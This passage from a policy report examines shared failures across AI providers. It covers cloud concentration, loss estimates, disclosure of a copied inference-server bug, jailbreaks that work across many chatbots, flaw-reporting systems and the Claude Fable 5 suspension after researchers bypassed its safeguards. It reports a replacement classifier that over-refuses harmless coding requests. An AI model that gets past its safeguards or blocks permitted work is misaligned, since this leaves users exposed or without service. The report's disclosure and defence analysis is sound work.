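The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) provides similar oversight. In November 2025 the EU designated 19 companies under the act, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM. Cecchetti and colleagues state that DORA covers critical suppliers only for their cloud computing. This description looks too narrow, because Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) also lists the London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy. More importantly, they object that the law aims to make each supplier resilient but does not consider the risks that these suppliers create for the whole system. British and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate more closely, which is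 useful when a cloud serves banks in both the UK and the EU.

### What the estimates lack

Every number in the three-provider example is assumed, although the arithmetic is exact. In a foreword to the review by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw describes AI risk management as still immature, with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence.

The first problem is estimating how often providers fail. If three similar providers had each operated for five years without a severe failure, the yearly failure rate per provider could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below 2% would take about 150 years of combined operation without such a failure, and the providers' models, machines and staff would change many times in that period.

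Assessors also lack complete customer lists. If A's share were really 60% instead of 50%, its failure would cost $600 million. British financial firms will have to give supervisors more detail about their suppliers from 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. Most other sectors have no such requirement.

The average loss per customer can hide a few very large losses. If 50 of A's 5,000 customers would each lose $10 million and the rest $100,000 each, the total would be $995 million, almost twice the original estimate. An assessor who surveyed 100 customers at random would have about a 37% chance of missing all 50. It is therefore better to survey all the largest customers and a sample of the rest.

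Correlations between provider failures are even harder to measure. Correlations between models' answers cannot be used instead, because two models can make the same mistakes while running on unrelated machines. In the example with one shared cloud, the correlation between any two providers' failures is about 0.5, but the cloud fails only once in 100 years on average, so an assessor cannot wait for enough joint failures to check this figure. The dependency map can show whether a common cause exists, and a drill can show whether the providers survive the loss of a cloud region, but neither gives a yearly probability.

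Despite these gaps, the assessor can vary each assumption and see which ones change a decision. If the failure rate in the example were 0.4% instead of 2%, the expected loss would fall by 80%, to $4 million, but the one-in-200 loss would fall only to $300 million. An insurer deciding how much money to hold would therefore gain more from knowing whether the providers share a cloud than from a better estimate of the failure rate.

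### Whether organisations would adapt

Critics often object that such scenarios exaggerate the danger by treating customers as helpless. Real organisations postpone work, switch providers or return to manual procedures. They may also depend less on AI than a list of users suggests. In the British survey reported by 凤凰网, 80% of financial firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to carry out trades within a year. The Bank of England saw no evidence yet that firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, according to *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*.

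Recent outages partly support the objection. The firm that can manage for four hours would have lost nothing when Claude failed for just under three hours on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's 6-hour, 42-minute outage on 23 July would have cost the firm about $13,500, less than a seventh of the loss in the scenario. Both outages were much shorter than 24 hours, so they show that organisations can get through short interruptions but provide little evidence about long ones.

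Switching also takes money and preparation. Cecchetti and colleagues expect significant costs for firms that have to leave a provider in trouble, and they warn that people who rely completely on AI may lose the ability to do the work themselves. Their example of a service without substitutes is the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update disabled millions of Windows computers in July 2024 (they give the year as 2025). Staff had to repair each machine by hand, so customers could not end the disruption by choosing another supplier.

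Customers also have to notice a failure before they can adapt to it, and many had no clear sign of Anthropic's routing error in August 2025. After the malicious LiteLLM releases of 2026, switching to another library could prevent further theft but could not recover credentials the attackers already had.

An assessor can include adaptation in the estimate. Suppose 60% of customers have a backup with another of the three providers, which cuts their loss from $100,000 to $10,000 each. The average loss is then $46,000, and a failure at A costs $230 million instead of $500 million. If all three providers run on one cloud and it fails, the backups fail too, so the largest loss is still $1 billion. It would fall to $460 million if those customers kept backups with enough capacity outside that cloud.

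## Reporting and repairing flaws that many applications share

The harm from a shared flaw also depends on how quickly somebody repairs it. The person who finds it has to tell those who can fix it without telling attackers. Software developers use an established procedure called *coordinated disclosure*. The finder reports the flaw privately, the developer prepares a repair, and neither publishes the details until users can install the repair. This period of silence is called an *embargo*. The procedure works much better for a bug in an inference server than for a harmful behaviour that several models share.

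### A bug with a maintainer and a patch

Researchers at Oligo Security found that Meta's software for running its Llama models unpacked data from the network in a way that let attackers run their own code on the server. They told Meta, which quickly released a *patch*, a corrected piece of code. The flaw received a CVE number, CVE-2024-50050, so everyone from the maintainer to a hospital's IT department could refer to it by the same name.

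Oligo then searched other inference servers and found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it from one project to another, sometimes as whole files. The Hacker News (2025) also lists Microsoft among the affected companies. According to DigiconAsia, each major implementation received its own CVE number. Separate numbers make sense for repairs, because each server has its own maintainers and patch, but someone who only counted the entries would see several flaws instead of one copied mistake.

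The maintainers of every copy should hear about such a flaw first, because they have to write the patches. Large operators such as cloud providers may also need early notice so they can install a patch the day it comes out. Customers and the public should hear last. In this case, Oligo found the other copies only after Meta had released its patch. Anyone else who studied that patch could have searched for the same code while the other servers were still unprotected.

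Users have little time to install a fix once a flaw is public. In April 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in LMDeploy, another inference server, less than 13 hours after its disclosure (The Hacker News, 2026). Someone who waited three days before installing every new release, including urgent fixes, would have stayed exposed for at least 59 hours after the attacks began.

The CVE catalogue is also under strain. Participants at a CVE Program (2026) forum in July said that AI tools that find flaws had added work at every stage, from checking reports to assigning numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* quotes a US official who expects the growth to accelerate. Zhao and colleagues were still waiting for CVE numbers for some of GRIEF's findings when they published.

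### A behaviour with several owners

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated repairs among software companies since 1988. In 2025 it tried to do the same for two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on many services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One affected eight services and the other seven, and inputs like these give a model pool a low SAR.

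The companies had between 17 and 50 days to respond before the CERT Coordination Center published its report on 25 April. According to the report, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the centre notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. Of these seven, only DeepSeek has a statement in the record. It regarded the report as an ordinary jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture. The record has no entry for Microsoft, although Microsoft's Copilot was among the affected services. The centre wrote that various companies had changed their services to stop the jailbreaks but did not name them, so customers could not tell whether their own provider had made changes.

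The record lists no CVE number for either jailbreak. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers for its own products, but its rules exclude jailbreaks and other model behaviour, and generally exclude faults on its servers, where customers have nothing to install.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this approach. It argues that a CVE entry should describe a specific weakness that somebody can fix, and proposes asking whether the problem is unique to one model. Hostile inputs can mislead almost any model, so separate entries for each model would only repeat what security specialists already know. The one possible exception is a model whose training data an attacker has poisoned, since users could identify the bad file and replace it.

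This is a good argument for keeping a catalogue of patches short. But NVIDIA's test excludes a flaw because many models have it, and assessors most need a common name for flaws of that kind. Without one, five providers can each record the same jailbreak under a different internal number and never learn that they share it.

Repairs are often incomplete because a filter that blocks one wording may miss a variant. *Agents of Chaos* covers literature that pairs attacks on agents with safeguards. Researchers had directly tested only 278 of the 660 pairs, and strong protection was uncommon.

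When several providers must fix the same flaw, it is also hard to decide when an embargo should end. If eight providers each have an independent 90% chance of blocking a jailbreak within 30 days, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.9<sup>8</sup> ≈ 43%. If the finder publishes the exact wording on day 30, it has a 57% chance of still working against at least one provider, and attackers no longer have to search for it. If the finder waits for every provider, one that never answers can delay publication forever. One compromise is to set the same deadline for all providers and then publish only a general description.

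### Who receives the reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and other researchers, makes three proposals for outside reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it concerned. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that coordination centres could do this with tags. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to reports tagged "cybersecurity".

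Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the policies that addressed specific AI flaws, 71% listed prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads) as in scope, but only 27% listed jailbreaking.

Part of the 2025 proposal now exists. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. They then built an open-source form with six required fields. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may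 be illegal even to possess as evidence. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable report and, if the reporter agrees, sends it to the relevant developers, security agencies and incident databases.

Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. They have also not yet addressed flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's interface. For now, a person who reports a flaw in one model has to work out which models derived from it may have the same flaw.

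Contracts can stop a report from reaching other providers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object to the broad confidentiality agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic require in their bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction. It is unclear whether a participant whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may tell the competitor. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 explicitly allows this. Other companies may not respond to reports. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automatic reply.

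Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to notify all affected developers at the same time, under a limited embargo, and to publish how long each developer takes to fix a flaw. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he knows the problem well but also has a professional interest in how the industry organises this work. Membership would be voluntary at first, so companies that ignore reports now might not join.

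### Deciding how much to publish

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, had to decide how much to publish after testing eight downloadable models against known jailbreak techniques. The jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) recommends that release decisions should consider how severe a weakness is, whether attacks transfer to other models, and whether anyone can patch it. MLCommons treated every publication as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one.

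The three criteria can lead to very different decisions. If a jailbreak makes one hosted model write insults, the finder can safely describe it publicly once the provider has blocked it. If a jailbreak makes many downloadable models give instructions for a weapon, describing it may never be safe, because unrepaired copies will remain in use.

MLCommons published an overall grade for each model, and results for each type of harm averaged over all eight models. It withheld the prompts, the code and each model's results for each type of harm, though authorised auditors can examine them. An organisation choosing among the models therefore cannot currently see which is weakest against a particular harm. MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than the averages for weapons of mass destruction. Child-safety experts advised that each model's results on child sexual exploitation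 would help organisations that respond to abuse, so MLCommons plans to release those results once it can give margins of error.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 began with a report to the US government. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials two days later to say that its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model and did not provide details of the threat. An official said that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it.

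On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and every application built on the model lost access to it until 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. If so, many models shared the behaviour, but the government's order removed only Anthropic's. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who had seen Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. Officials replied that no other model had reached the level of ability that worried them.

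CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends that US agencies set up a permanent process for handling reported jailbreaks. The agencies would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and judge its severity before choosing a response. These tests would show whether attackers could do the same things with other models if one were removed.

After the dispute, Anthropic and several partners drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for cyber jailbreaks. It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Reviewers may raise the result, for example if no repair is likely soon, but may not lower it.

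The first score could understate a shared flaw. If five models give the same dangerous help, each provider can count the others as existing tools and rate its own flaw as minor. That rating is reasonable for one provider acting alone, since blocking one source out of five achieves little. But none of the four scores measures how many models have the flaw, so someone also has to assess the models as a group.

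### One update for every customer

To repair Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate program that checks requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic could install it for all customers at once. However, it blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also reported. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An application could therefore start getting some of its answers from a different model without any change to its code.

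Downloadable models avoid such sudden changes, but repairs take longer to reach them. Suppose a flaw affects 1,000 applications and the developer needs two days to prepare a repair. If all the applications use a hosted model, total exposure is 2,000 application-days. If each application's owner runs a separate copy, and 5% of the remaining owners install the repair each day, the average owner takes another 20 days and total exposure is 22,000 application-days. After 30 days, 21% of the copies would still have the flaw. But if the repair is faulty and the developer takes a day to notice, it would disrupt all 1,000 applications using the hosted model, compared with only 50 of those using separate copies.

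A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. A repair protects people who install it, but someone who wants to misuse the model can keep the old copy.

A provider can reduce the risk of a faulty update with a *staged release*, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version first. If the old filter refuses 1% of harmless coding requests and the new one refuses 1.5%, the provider would need about 7,700 harmless requests for each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A large provider can collect that many quickly, but it has to know which requests are harmless.

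Failures that affect few applications are harder to find. Suppose an update breaks 10 of 10,000 applications. If the provider first gives it to 1% of customers, chosen at random, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the ten is among them. If it sends 1% of everyone's requests to the new version, all ten will probably be affected, but only in about one request out of 100, and their developers may dismiss the errors as noise. Providers can catch more of these failures by choosing test customers with different languages, tools and libraries.

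Customers can run their own tests if the provider lets them pin a model version. A dental clinic could send the same 300 typical requests to the old and new versions before switching. If the new version handled all 300 correctly, its true failure rate on such requests would probably be below 1%.

The safeguards around a model may change even when a customer pins the model version. Fable 5's new classifier is separate from the model, so a customer could keep the same model and still have more requests refused. Providers have good reason not to let customers keep an old classifier, because people who misuse the model would keep it too. Providers could still give each classifier a version number and include it in every reply, so that customers can connect a sudden change to an update.

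### What incident reports and audits can reveal

Regulators need to recognise when one flaw lies behind many incidents. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The usual deadline is 15 days, or two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

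California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control over a model, but not ordinary outages or wrong answers. A report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

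Neither law requires a report to name the library, relay or cloud involved. An authority may discover these when it investigates an incident, but it would have to investigate several incidents to notice a shared component. Under the EU rules, reports of incidents with the same cause may also go to authorities in different countries. FLARE-AI records the affected model in a standard form, but it does not prepare reports for regulators.

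Audits have a similar gap. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. In December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor can check whether a company tests its updates and answers reports, but one who sees only that company cannot tell whether its incidents and a competitor's had the same cause unless somebody combines the findings.

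A few extra fields in each incident report would make shared causes much easier to detect. The most useful are the start time, the model and filter versions, and the library, relay, inference server and cloud. Suppose 10% of all applications use relay R, and 9 of the 20 incident reports in one week list it. If R had nothing to do with the incidents, two reports would list it on average, and the chance of nine or more would be about 1 in 17,000. A regulator could check 1,000 components as widely used as R every week and expect a false alarm this strong about once in 17 weeks.

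The method needs a dependency map to supply the 10% figure and companies to fill in the fields. If companies left the relay field blank in half the reports and named R in five of the other ten, the chance of this happening by coincidence would rise to about 1 in 600. Among 1,000 components, the regulator would then expect one or two equally strong false alarms every week.
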